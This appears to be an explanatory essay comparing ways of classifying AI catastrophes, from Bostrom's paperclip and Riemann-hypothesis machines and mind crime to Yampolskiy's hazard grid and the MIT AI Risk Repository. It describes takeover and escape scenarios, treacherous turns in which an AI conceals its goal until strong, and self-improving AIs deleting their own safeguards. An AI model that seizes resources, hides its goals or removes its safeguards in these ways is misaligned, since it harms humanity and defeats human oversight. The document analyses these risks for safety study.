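In infrastructure profusion, an AI uses most of the available resources to pursue its goal, at humanity's expense. In one of Bostrom's two examples, an AI that manages a factory has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then ever larger parts of the observable universe into paperclips. In the other, an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis.

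Bostrom argues that a limited goal might not solve the problem. An AI that wants only a million paperclips might never stop working, even after making them, because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. It might have miscounted, or its memory of making the paperclips might be false.

Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI and failure 0. It has made its million paperclips and is 1 − 10^−9 sure of this, which leaves one chance in a billion that it has fallen short. A vast recount, using computers the size of a planet, would find and make good 999 out of every 1,000 possible shortfalls. (Counting alone adds no paperclips, so the recount has value only because the AI can replace what is missing.) The chance of success would then rise to 1 − 10^−12. If *c* is the cost of the recount, its net value is:

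(1 − 10^−12) − (1 − 10^−9) − *c* = 9.99 × 10^−10 − *c*

When *c* is zero, the result is tiny but positive, so an AI that always takes the best available action will do the recount. It will then consider another one, which could add at most 10^−12. Asking for exactly a million paperclips, or for any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000, does not remove the doubt.

By the same calculation, the AI would stop if continuing meant losing even one billionth of the value of success. But using up a planet is a loss to the AI only if it has another use for the planet, and an AI with a single goal that it has almost certainly achieved would not. One of Grace's readers objected that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimizing. Losing power would restrain a weak system, but one with a decisive strategic advantage could get electricity without anyone paying for it.

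A rival would change the result. If the AI thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that building its giant computers would provoke a rival into destroying it and its paperclips, the expected loss would be a thousand times the gain. A little concern for people would have the same effect. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss a critic's suggestion that an AI might want power, but not enough to exterminate humanity, much as a state seeks power but may give some weight to the welfare of foreigners. If human survival were worth even a millionth as much to the AI as its paperclips, it would not kill everyone for a gain of less than a billionth.

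The argument is therefore sound for the agent Bostrom describes, but it depends on much more than great intelligence. The agent must maximize, give no weight to anything outside its goal, and be safe from retaliation. An open-ended goal is harder to restrain, because the gain from more paperclips could grow until it outweighed any fixed concern for people. An AI that spared humanity might still leave people very little. Bostrom allows exceptions for unusual motivation systems and for goals that penalize large effects on the world. He claims it will be much easier for people to believe they have a solution than to have one.

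Bostrom is less convincing about "satisficing", which means accepting an outcome or plan that is good enough. A satisficing AI might stop searching once it had a plan with a 95 per cent chance of producing a million paperclips. Bostrom replies that the first such plan it thinks of might be the one that maximizes the probability of success, which would require all the infrastructure he warns about. This is possible, but he gives no reason to expect it, and a designer could make the AI consider small plans first. In a commentary published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, the philosopher John Danaher was unsure what to make of these replies, because it is hard to tell how far-fetched a possibility must be before people can ignore it.

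Another reader proposed the goal "Make 10 paperclips and then do nothing", on the condition that the AI not kill anyone or prevent the world from going on as usual. The reader argued that an AI able to understand "make 10 paperclips" should be able to understand the rest. The argument is more plausible for a system that learns its concepts from human language than for one whose programmers define every term by hand. Even so, as with "Make us happy", the programmers still have to make the AI pursue what the sentence means as well as understand it.

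### Pinker's objection

Steven Pinker denies that intelligence brings an urge to dominate. In the passage that *Superintelligence 12* quotes, he accuses the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence and asks why AI should not develop along female lines instead. He accepts that an evil genius might build murderous robots on purpose. But he argues that this person would need to combine a taste for mass murder with a gift for technology, recruit a team that kept the secret perfectly, and avoid detection and bad luck. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives a small number.

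Like the sand-counting AI, the paperclip maker needs no urge to dominate, and a gentler character would not stop it while its final goal was still paperclips. A caring goal does not guarantee safety either, since even "Make us happy", which is about as nurturing as a goal can be, can still go wrong. One reader thought Pinker was partly right for a different reason, arguing that a person who pursued only one narrow aim would seem psychotic, and that people roughly balance many aims without combining them into a single score. Someone replied that evolution made human minds messy and that a designer starting from scratch could give an AI one overall score.

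Pinker's argument about multiplying probabilities is more useful than his psychological argument as an objection to Bostrom. A malignant failure requires several things to go wrong together. Some project must build a superintelligence, fail to notice that its goal is wrong, and let it gain a decisive strategic advantage. The product of these probabilities might not be small, though, because the steps are not independent. An AI intelligent enough to gain the advantage is also more likely to be able to conceal its goal.

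### The Riemann machine and the proof of 2026

The story of the mathematical machine is older than Bostrom's book. The LessWrong wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* names the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as the story's possible source, and Bostrom also credits him. In 2001 Yudkowsky used the story to illustrate a subgoal stomp. Bostrom's 2002 paper, which left the mathematical problem unnamed, used it as an example of sudden extinction. In 2014 he put it under infrastructure profusion, because the answer is harmless and is what people wanted, while the hardware does the damage. The machine behaves the same way each time, but Yudkowsky classified it by its goal, and Bostrom first by what humanity loses and then by its means.

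AI has since been tried on the Riemann hypothesis itself. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how an employee had asked the company's AI model, Claude, to "take a real stab" at it. Claude failed, but it improved a long-standing result on the minimum share of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that obey the hypothesis. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), this took a day and a half, about 60 subordinate AI agents and 31 million tokens (short pieces of text) of output.

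On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, found with Claude. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* says the work took six weeks. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and announced the next day that every step was valid.

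Claude's August attempt at the proof does not refute Bostrom. His argument concerns an AI that has the answer as its final goal and is strong enough to take whatever might help, even if the proof doesn't require a solar system's worth of computers. Claude worked on the problem because people asked it to, and it had no decisive strategic advantage. It ended with a lesser result and did not try to seize more computers, which is mild evidence that such a system treats a request as a limited task. But an AI that wanted the proof above all else, and was too weak to take over, might have behaved the same way.

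The checking of the proof is a better comparison with Bostrom's machine. Understanding AI notes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. People were willing to stop there and start studying how the proof works. Bostrom's machine would build more computers to reduce any remaining doubt, however small. An AI can be good enough at mathematics to prove the Riemann hypothesis without treating doubt this way.

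The proof is more informative about how soon a project might have the "great deal of success" that a malignant failure requires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky, who called the problem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Yudkowsky expected the same methods to make AI very good at anything that people can reliably test, including building better AI. *Understanding AI* raises the opposite possibility, that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that AI research will soon speed up but thinks it is lucky that superhuman research has arrived before broad autonomy in the real world. Snider also argues that a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities extend to new areas but its alignment with human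 aims does not, has not happened. That argument concerns what AI will try to do as well as what it can do, but it cannot rule out a treacherous turn, because Bostrom expected a dangerous AI to behave well while it was weak.

### Mind crime

Mind crime is harm to morally relevant minds inside an AI's computation. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be conscious. Bostrom imagines an AI that creates trillions of simulated people to learn about human psychology, exposes them to various experiences, and deletes them when it has learned enough, much as laboratories kill rats at the end of an experiment.

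The AI might also use simulated minds to bargain. It could threaten to torture them, or promise to treat them well, to influence someone outside who cares about them. Or it could create so many that people outside no longer knew whether they were simulated themselves. One of Grace's readers gave an example with 63 billion simulated people and 7 billion who seem to be real. Somebody with no other evidence should put their chance of being simulated at 63/70, or 90 per cent. The reader added that people in this position who considered simulated minds unimportant would probably be including themselves.

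Nobody knows how large this danger is. Bostrom asks whether an AI could predict human behaviour accurately without simulating a brain in enough detail to make it conscious, and whether common methods such as reinforcement learning might themselves produce experience. Even a low probability of consciousness matters when there are so many simulations. If a trillion simulations each had one chance in a thousand of being conscious, the expected number of conscious minds would be a billion. Bostrom does not think creating them is always wrong, since much would depend on how they lived.

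The joke table of 2003 included a case like this, in which an otherwise perfect AI had created and destroyed vast numbers of people while it was learning. One reader called this a qualified success, because the AI would stop once it understood what it was doing, and the good it did afterwards would far outweigh the harm. An AI whose values allowed it to continue for as long as it existed would be much worse. The reader's distinction is useful, although "success" may be the wrong word for the first case, given the harm to the simulated people.

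### How well the three classes hold together

Danaher, in the IEET commentary, treats infrastructure profusion as a special case of perverse instantiation. He is right on a literal reading of Bostrom's definition, since an AI that dismantles the solar system to settle a question in mathematics has satisfied its goal in a way its programmers never intended. Bostrom also uses the same examples for both categories. He introduces wireheading as a perverse instantiation and then uses it to illustrate infrastructure profusion. He classifies the harm from the paperclip AI's factories as infrastructure profusion and the harm from too many paperclips as perverse instantiation.

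The distinction between perverse instantiation and infrastructure profusion is still worth keeping because they need different remedies. A better definition of happiness might prevent an AI from implanting electrodes in people's brains to make them happy. But even if programmers perfectly defined a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an AI seeking one could still turn the solar system into computing hardware unless they also limited the resources it could use. Mind crime requires a limit on what the AI may compute. The three classes make most sense when separated by where the harm lies, which can be in the result, in what the AI builds to achieve it, or in the AI's own computations.

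Mind crime fits the label "malignant" less well. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* objects that it doesn't stop actual humans from carrying on with their lives and could easily happen twice. The objection is clearly right if malignant failures must involve human extinction, as they do in Grace's summary. Bostrom's definition is broader and covers any future mostly empty of what people have reason to value. Mind crime on a large enough scale could meet that definition, but a smaller case would be terrible without being existential, because humanity would get another try.

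The reading group also produced a five-part alternative:

- **Design by fools:** people ask for something clearly unfriendly and get it.
- **Perverse instantiation and infrastructure profusion:** the AI does what people ask, in a destructive way they did not foresee.
- **Partial perverse instantiation and mind crime:** the AI's behaviour is partly friendly and partly not, as when it mistreats simulated minds to learn how to treat people well.
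- **Partial instantiation:** some of the request is impossible, and the AI does the rest, with badly unbalanced results.
- **Value drift:** the AI's code changes, and it no longer does what people asked.

This list compares what people asked for with what the AI does, so it keeps to one question more clearly than Bostrom's does. Like Danaher, it merges two of Bostrom's classes, which loses the difference between their remedies. Its last two entries add failures that Bostrom's list lacks. In the first, an AI told to end all disease and to feed the larger population that results might manage only the former, and cause a famine without misreading anything. The second, value drift, covers a goal that was right when the programmers installed it but later changed. Yudkowsky's Nightmare Scenario of 2001, in which an innocent error flattens an AI's whole goal system, is a case of value drift and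 fits none of Bostrom's three classes.

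## Sorting by what humanity loses

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts existential risks, including asteroids and nuclear war as well as AI, by what humanity loses. The same fault in an AI can lead to different losses. An AI whose goals drift might kill everyone, or it might keep people alive in a world that none of them would have chosen.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom based the names of the four classes on lines from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" and the title of a book on general relativity. Three of the definitions depend on "posthumanity", his word for a society whose members, through technology, have much greater abilities and much longer lives than people have now.

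- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, either by accident or because someone destroys it deliberately.
- In a crunch, human life continues in some form, but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman.
- In a shriek, a posthuman society arises but achieves only an extremely narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization gradually and irreversibly loses the things people value, or ends up with a tiny fraction of what it could have had.

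Bostrom classed the machine that turns the solar system into a calculator as a bang, under the heading "Badly programmed superintelligence". He ranked the bangs roughly by probability and put this one fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation that humanity may be living in.

AI, or something close to it, could cause all three shrieks he describes. A flawed superintelligence may take over and carry out its mistaken goals. An upload (a human mind copied into a computer) may repeatedly improve its own intelligence and stop anyone else from uploading, so that the future reflects one person's preferences. Or a small group may control the first superintelligence and use it to set up a permanent, intolerant world government.

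Bostrom sets out the whimper that involves AI in eleven steps in an appendix. Uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than animals. Some would spend part of their resources on "hobbies", activities that people may value but that give no competitive advantage. Others would put everything into growth. If both groups started with equal resources, and the hobbyists' resources grew by 1 per cent a year while their rivals' grew by 2 per cent, the hobbyists would own about one part in 19,000 of the total after a thousand years. They would still be richer than when they started if everyone respected their property, but they could die out if not.

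A society could tax agents without hobbies to keep the balance, but societies without such a tax would outgrow it. Bostrom concluded that preventing the whimper might require a singleton, although in the baseline story the singleton usually destroys humanity. The whimper can also happen without an error in any AI's goal, so a designer who checked each AI separately might find nothing wrong.

None of the crunches he describes involves AI, but in a note to that list he considers a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back forever. He questions whether this could count as a "whimper", though from the context he seems to have meant "crunch". The machine would have to be too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself; otherwise the case would be a shriek.

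One badly programmed superintelligence can therefore cause a bang, a shriek or perhaps a crunch. This is harmless in a scheme that sorts results, as long as each result has only one class. A bigger problem is that the class can depend on whether people count the machine as intelligent life. A bang requires the extinction of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, which arguably includes a superintelligence built here. Read literally, the definition would then exclude a paperclip maker that kills everyone and keeps working. Bostrom plainly meant to include it, since his entry describes an AI whose goals lead it to annihilate humankind.

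Each of the four lists also has a catch-all entry, "something unforeseen". Bostrom ranked it seventh of eleven among the bangs, ahead of natural disease and asteroids, although he offered the order only as a basis for discussion. Because the scheme sorts by outcome, a newly discovered way to destroy the world can still count as a bang, but an unfamiliar kind of loss would be harder to classify.

### The classification of 2013

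*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity". A civilization is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels.

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Bang |
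| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Crunch |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Shriek |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then permanently loses them | Whimper |

Bostrom calls this scheme "improved" without listing the improvements, but comparing the definitions shows several. The 2002 scheme had no class for a humanity that slowly died out before becoming posthuman, because a bang had to be sudden and a whimper required a posthuman civilization. In the new scheme, speed doesn't matter. The classes also form a simple decision tree. If humanity never reaches maturity, the class depends on whether it survives; otherwise, the class depends on whether the flaw was there from the start.

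The second branch changes the class of the evolutionary whimper. Bostrom now puts destructive competition among machine intelligences under flawed realization, in a subclass called "ephemeral realization", where a good beginning is bound to decay. He argues that people need not worry about subsequent ruination, because all they can do about it now is reach maturity in good condition. By treating the competition as a flaw in that condition, he keeps it among the problems worth working on today. This classification depends on judging whether the decay was inevitable from the start, which may be very hard.

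The new scheme does not settle what to call an AI takeover. Bostrom still defines "humanity" as intelligent life originating on Earth, and he says that a sufficiently powerful civilization of superintelligent machines would count as technologically mature. His examples of flawed realization include a future in which machines without consciousness replace biological intelligence, leaving great wealth and nobody to enjoy it. By these definitions, if an AI kills every human being and then reaches technological maturity, the outcome is flawed realization. It is human extinction only if the AI also dies out before reaching maturity, though a reader going by the class names would call both cases human extinction.

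Bostrom describes extinction and stagnation in factual terms, but he acknowledges that the other two classes require a value judgement. Stagnation also counts as a catastrophe only because of a view about value. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to about 10^16 lives of ordinary length. Bostrom gives a figure of 10^52 for a civilization that spread through space and ran minds on computers. If humanity could never leave Earth but gave all 10^16 people excellent lives, it would achieve one part in 10^36 of that potential. Someone who does not think value adds up in this way could reasonably call such a history a success. Bostrom treats adding up value across lives as a simplifying assumption and argues that other ethical views also give reasons to prevent existential catastrophes.

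### Suffering on an astronomical scale

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) criticizes Bostrom's 2002 definition for grouping extinction with vast suffering. It defines suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of events that cause suffering in "cosmically significant" amounts, relative to the future suffering that people could expect and do something about.

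An AI indifferent to suffering might build fleets of worker robots or simulate whole Earths for research, and some of the minds involved might suffer, which would be mind crime on the largest scale. In a conflict, one side might also threaten to create suffering to extort a more compassionate opponent. The Center argues that even if each scenario is improbable, the chance that at least one will happen may be fairly high. For example, twenty independent scenarios with a 2 per cent chance each give a 33 per cent chance of at least one. But many of these scenarios assume that software can suffer. If it cannot, none of those can happen, so treating them as independent overstates the chance of at least one.

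S-risks fit badly in a scheme built on lost potential, because extinction already destroys all of it. A future full of torture might lose no more potential than extinction, though many people would think it far worse. In the 2013 scheme it would be a flawed realization, alongside a future whose inhabitants are merely much less happy than they could have been. Bostrom saw that some fates might be worse than death, and in a note he suggests extending his scale of severity to "hellish", but he does not pursue the idea.

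An s-risk can also leave humanity's potential almost intact. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a future with 10^35 happy beings and an event that adds 10^25 unhappy ones. That would be more than a quadrillion unhappy beings for every person alive today, but only one for every ten billion happy beings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats s-risks as a special class of existential risks, but this example is an s-risk without being an existential risk. The two categories do overlap, since a future that consisted mostly of suffering would belong to both.

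The difference affects what people should do, because work that prevents extinction makes any future more likely, including a terrible one. The Center compares this to buying lottery tickets over possible futures. Whether the work is worth doing depends on the odds and on how much happiness a person thinks can make up for a given amount of suffering.

### The loss of meaning

Yampolskiy's 2015 grid sorts AIs by how and when they became dangerous, but he later adopted a classification by outcome. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he distinguishes existential risk, in which everyone is dead; suffering risk, in which everyone wishes they were dead; and "ikigai risk", in which people have lost meaning in their lives.

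Ikigai is a Japanese word for a reason or purpose to live. In *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy introduced the term "i-risk" for situations in which humans, and perhaps other minds, cannot pursue their ikigai. Ziesche says in Ikigai Tribe's *The Impact of AI on Ikigai With Dr. Soenke Ziesche* that surviving without suffering is not enough if people have no purpose.

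In this division, "existential" means extinction, a narrower sense than Bostrom's. Yampolskiy's main example of suffering risk is also narrower than the Center's. He imagines a malicious person who uses AI to end ageing and then tortures everyone for as long as possible, whereas the Center also worries about non-human minds that suffer as a side effect. He also mentions a future in which people live safely but decide nothing, like animals in a zoo. None of the three classes clearly covers this outcome, because these people might not suffer and some might find a purpose.

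Lex Fridman, who hosts the podcast, objected that people still play chess and hold tournaments although computers play far better. Ziesche and Yampolskiy, in *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, accept that people could continue their old work as a pastime, but expect them to find it frustrating when AI does it much better and faster. Chess is good evidence against that prediction, but weaker evidence about the loss of a job, because a chess player does not need anyone to depend on the result. The Ikigai-9, a questionnaire the paper discusses, includes the statement that something or someone needs one's existence, and a hobby may not replace being needed.

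They propose virtual worlds as a remedy, in which a doctor could treat simulated patients or a student could learn a language invented by an AI. They warn that the simulated characters might be sentient, in which case people would have to avoid harming them. Creating many conscious patients so that doctors could feel useful might reduce an i-risk but create an s-risk.

Yampolskiy sounded less worried in an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). He pointed out that retired people already live without work and doubted that anyone would be bored. He called a world in which AI did all the jobs one of the best outcomes, because people would still be alive. Loss of meaning still deserves its own class, since it could happen even if every AI worked as intended. But people who kept control of their society could try to reverse it, so it would often not be an existential catastrophe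 in Bostrom's sense.

### A ladder of well-being

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, arrange outcomes on a ladder of human well-being:

1. "Lone wolf": at least one human survives, perhaps as an upload.
2. "AI survivors": a group survives and may be able to rebuild civilization to some extent.
3. "No AI": no AI catastrophe happens, because the world enforces a comprehensive ban.
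4. "Better now": civilization continues in almost its present form, with benefits such as cures for disease and ageing.
5. "Infinite good": a benevolent AI gives people the best possible future, which they cannot yet imagine.

They consider only the top three rungs acceptable, because they expect the bottom two to involve terrible suffering and probably end in extinction. They object that Bostrom counts everything below the full achievement of human potential as an existential risk, although achieving little is different from dying out. This overstates his position, since he counts only drastic losses of potential, but the ladder does separate degrees of survival that he groups together. The ladder has no rung for fates worse than extinction, and its criterion changes on the way up, from how many people survive, to whether AI exists, to how well people live.

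Two outcome schemes can classify the "No AI" rung very differently. Turchin and Denkenberger find it acceptable, and Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence. But Bostrom counts the ability to create superintelligent minds as part of technological maturity, so a permanent ban could count as permanent stagnation. He would allow for a civilization that could build such minds quickly and easily but chose not to, though a ban that left this option open would be easier to break. People who disagree about the ban would have to agree on what they value before they could agree on how to classify it.

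### Slow losses and remedies

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller, connected disruptions gradually cross critical thresholds. Researchers who start by asking what humanity could lose are more likely to notice the accumulative kind, because they don't have to identify a dangerous machine first. Bostrom described his evolutionary whimper while Yudkowsky was looking for mistakes in the design of a single AI. Bostrom also saw a reason to act early, because a race to colonize space might be impossible to stop once it had begun.

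Slow losses are hard to classify while they are happening because every class requires permanence. Bostrom says that a Nazi-style regime lasting ten years would be horrible but "endurable", since humanity could recover. The same regime would be a crunch if it permanently stopped technological progress. In its second year, people could agree about everything that had happened and still disagree about how to classify it.

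Knowing the class of a loss would not show how to prevent it either. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* further divides s-risks by cause into side effects of large projects, deliberate harms, and risks that arise without any agent. Bostrom's shrieks need a similar division. Better tests might reveal in time that programmers had mistakenly given a superintelligence the wrong goal, but the same tests would help a small group that wants to rule the world build a more obedient machine.

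## Sorting by where the danger enters and when

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, posted a grid in 2015 that addressed the question "How did AI become hazardous?" and published it the next year. A mistake in a superintelligence's goal and a plot to rule the world with an obedient superintelligence can end in the same loss, but they belong in different cells of the grid. In films, a robot usually becomes self-aware and rebels, which Yampolskiy thought was probably the least likely way for AI to become hazardous.

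Yampolskiy's grid sorts dangers by whether they enter before or after deployment and by which of four sources they come from. The source can be someone's deliberate act, a mistake, the system's surroundings (which he calls "environment"), or changes the AI makes to itself ("independently").

| Source | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An insider sabotages the software | A hacker reverses the AI's objective |
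| By mistake | Builders copy the mind of a flawed person | The AI mishears a command |
| Environment | An AI arrives in a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips a bit in memory |
| Independently | A self-improving AI outgrows its rules | A more advanced AI deletes its safeguards |

### The eight cells

A saboteur needs access to the software but not a senior job. Yampolskiy mentions programmers, testers and even janitors, who might alter the code or feed the system harmful training data. He puts military robots in the same cell, along with software that commits crimes while shielding its owner from the law.

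After deployment, changing a single character in an AI's code might make it dangerous. Suppose an AI cures people because it tries to maximize its score, which is minus the number of cancer cases. If a hacker removes the minus sign, the AI does best by causing cancer, and it still has all its medical knowledge. People could also corrupt a deployed AI without touching its code, by lying to it or threatening something it cares about.

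Mistakes made while building a system include ordinary bugs and badly chosen goals. Builders who want a human-friendly AI might also upload the brain of someone they have not vetted, and get that person's greed and envy in a much more powerful form. Once a system is in use, it may misunderstand what people say to it. It could hear "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach", which is harmless in dictation software but could do damage if the system can carry out the command. Yampolskiy also imagines an AI that reads its user's thoughts so that they don't have to give orders, and acts on a nightmare.

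Yampolskiy's strangest cases are in the environment column. Astronomers searching for extraterrestrial intelligence might receive a complete AI in a signal, with no guarantee that it is friendly. Somebody would still have to run it, so this is also partly a mistake. Cosmic rays occasionally change single bits in computer hardware, and if one bit recorded whether an AI was friendly, one particle could turn it hostile. Yampolskiy considers this very unlikely but worth addressing. Engineers can make it much less likely by having the AI keep three copies of the bit and go with the majority. If each copy had an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping, the chance of at least two flipping would be about three in a trillion.

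In the last row, a seed AI that keeps rewriting itself might develop emotions or a wish for independence and stop following its builders' rules. A more advanced one might check its beliefs against the world, find that its friendliness corresponds to no fact, and delete it as a bias. This is plausible only if friendliness is a restriction the builders added on top of the AI's goals. If friendliness is the AI's final goal, Bostrom's argument applies, and the AI has reason to protect it.

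The grid sorts AIs by their history, so the same fault can appear in several cells. A saboteur, a careless programmer, a hacker or a cosmic ray could each have reversed the sign in the cancer example. The AI would behave the same way in each case, but the safeguards differ: checks on staff, better testing, stronger security or spare copies in memory. This makes the grid useful for prevention, but much less useful to people who already face a hostile AI, because they need to know its goals and abilities.

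### Is deliberate malevolence the hardest case?

Yampolskiy's main claim is that the most important problem in AI safety is AI that someone has deliberately made malevolent. He argues that a malicious designer can include every other kind of unsafe component, so this type of AI is the most dangerous and the hardest to defend against.

Suppose a malicious designer knows how to build every fault that could get into an AI by accident. The designer can then choose any combination of those faults, including the most harmful one, so the worst deliberate design is at least as bad as the worst accident.

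But the argument does not show that a typical malicious design would be worse than a typical accident. A dictator wants an AI that obeys, and a fraudster needs banks that still work. Some faults also interfere with each other, since an AI that misinterprets its orders makes a poor weapon. Only someone who wants destruction for its own sake would have a reason to choose the worst combination, and they would also have to know how to build it. If the builders got something they had not asked for, as Yudkowsky warned Hibbard they might, their project would belong under "by mistake", however bad their intentions.

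The argument from the worst case also doesn't show how often each kind of failure would happen. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 1,000 projects are each able to build a superintelligence. One is malicious and has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while each of the other 999 has a 1 per cent chance of causing one by accident. The first catastrophe would then be about twenty times as likely to be an accident as to be deliberate. Different figures could reverse the result, and the argument gives no basis for choosing between them.

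Yampolskiy's argument about defence is stronger. A saboteur can find out which tests engineers use and design around them, whereas a bug does not change while they look for it. But a superintelligence that had acquired a bad goal by accident could also design around the tests, as in a treacherous turn. The difference between malice and accident therefore matters most for weaker systems, where only the human attacker can plan around the defence.

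Yampolskiy's best argument is a reply to critics of AI safety research, among whom he counts Loosemore. They say that the supposed dangers are side effects of particular designs, which nobody may ever build. Yampolskiy replies that even if they are right, someone could still choose a dangerous design on purpose. For example, Loosemore wanted an AI to check its plans with people, but a malicious builder could leave the check out. Deliberate misuse would therefore remain a problem even if researchers learned how to prevent every accident, which is a good reason to work on it but not to rank it first.

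Yampolskiy thought people could do little about deliberate dangers once AI was widespread. A benevolent singleton might stop later malevolent AIs, but it might arrive too late or lack the power. He wanted to make creating malevolent AI a crime, which would require lawmakers to distinguish malevolent AI from more effective weapons.

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, borrowed another idea from computer security, where researchers publish attacks so that others can prepare for them. They offered what they believed were the first general guidelines for creating a malevolent AI. The comparison with security is only partly reassuring, because a software company can usually fix a published flaw, whereas Yampolskiy doubted that people would have much defence against a malevolent AI.

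### What counts as deployment

Yampolskiy also admits that a system can acquire dangerous properties both before and after deployment. For self-improving AI, he calls the difference between the two times "very blurry" and suggests dividing the cases by whether the AI has already passed human intelligence. This means that the last row of his grid is divided by the AI's intelligence, while the other three are divided by time of deployment. Turchin and Denkenberger later built a much finer scale based on the AI's level of intelligence.

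He also never defines deployment. One of his examples is an unsafe AI that its makers never mean to release from the laboratory, but that escapes with help from hackers or campaigners for machine rights. He puts it under "after deployment", although it was unsafe before it escaped. He does the same with an AI that passes every test for years before a treacherous turn, even though its bad goal may date from its training. In both cases he records when the danger came into the open, not when it entered the system. Recording two dates for each case would work better, one for when the fault arose and one for when the AI first had a chance to do harm.

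The way companies developed AI in 2025 and 2026 makes it even harder to draw a single line between dangers that enter before deployment and those that enter after. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024; new version March 2026) points out that companies now release, monitor, retrain and update their models in continuous cycles. If a company trains the second version of a model partly on people's conversations with the first, some users may teach the deployed version bad habits that are then trained into the second version before its release.

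Agents that work for days at a time are hard to classify for a different reason. One might write a wrong conclusion in its own notes on Tuesday and act on it until Friday. The underlying model would not have changed since its release, and a fresh copy would behave normally. The case belongs under "by mistake" if the notes are just a record, but under "independently" if rewriting them counts as the agent modifying itself.

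Slattery and colleagues consider an AI deployed once end users, not only its developers, use it. Under this definition, an agent that works on its own developer's software has not been deployed, although it may already be able to damage real systems. For safety purposes, a better boundary would be the moment an AI first gets access to anything it could harm.

### From the grid to the MIT repository

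Other researchers have adapted the grid for ordinary AI. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) added examples of hacking and noted that the grid covers every path to danger, however unlikely or mild. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) dropped the cases that sounded most like science fiction and kept only the deliberate and mistaken sources, which left four cells for the systems that existed at the time.

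The largest use is the AI Risk Repository, a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that Slattery and colleagues first released in August 2024 to bring the many existing lists of AI risks together. Their search in April 2024 found 17,288 different records. They screened the titles and abstracts of 7,945, using software that picked which records to show next based on their earlier choices. They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts and members of the public later suggested another 122, of which 31 qualified, for a total of 74.

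The team copied 1,725 risks from these documents, keeping the original wording where possible. To sort them by cause, they looked for an existing classification to improve and chose Yampolskiy's because it was simple, broad, clearly defined and widely cited. They tried it on a sample of risks, changed whatever did not work, and repeated this until the categories were stable.

The coders found "cause" too vague, since intent and timing are also causes in a sense. They replaced it with the person or thing whose decision or action led to the risk. They used "environment" only when nobody in particular had acted, so it became part of a general "other" category. The final version has three separate questions, and "other" covers anything mixed or unclear:

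| Question | Share of risks |
|---|---|
| Which entity causes the risk? | AI 42%, humans 38%, other 20% |
| Is the outcome intentional? | Yes 35%, no 35%, other 30% |
| When does it occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

The team could sort 1,480 of the 1,725 risks this way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) confirms that the MIT version derives from Yampolskiy's work and describes it as perhaps the most prominent classification of AI risks by cause.

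Separating the entity from its intent matters for superintelligence. The team's first translation of Yampolskiy's grid into their own terms counted everything an AI did independently as unintentional. In the final version, an outcome is intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, whoever has the goal. A paperclip-making AI that expects its factories to kill everyone therefore causes an intentional harm, even though its builders made a mistake. Since both descriptions are true, the class depends on which one an author emphasises.

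Three questions with three answers each give 27 combinations. *RiskNet* (2026), a collection of AI incidents from the news, drops the "other" answers, which leaves eight. Yampolskiy also had eight categories, but *RiskNet* adds separate ones for harms an AI causes intentionally and has no category that covers cosmic rays.

Nobody has yet formally tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way as the MIT team, and for most risks only one person chose the class. The "other" answers make the scheme complete and keep its categories from overlapping, but they also leave a quarter of the risks with no definite time.

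### What the shares measure

These percentages describe what authors write about. Each entry counts once, so an author who describes ten kinds of fraud affects the percentages ten times as much as one who describes a single route to extinction. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first release took about 770 categories of risk from 43 documents, an average of 18 each. An update in April 2025 added about 600 from nine documents, an average of 67 each.

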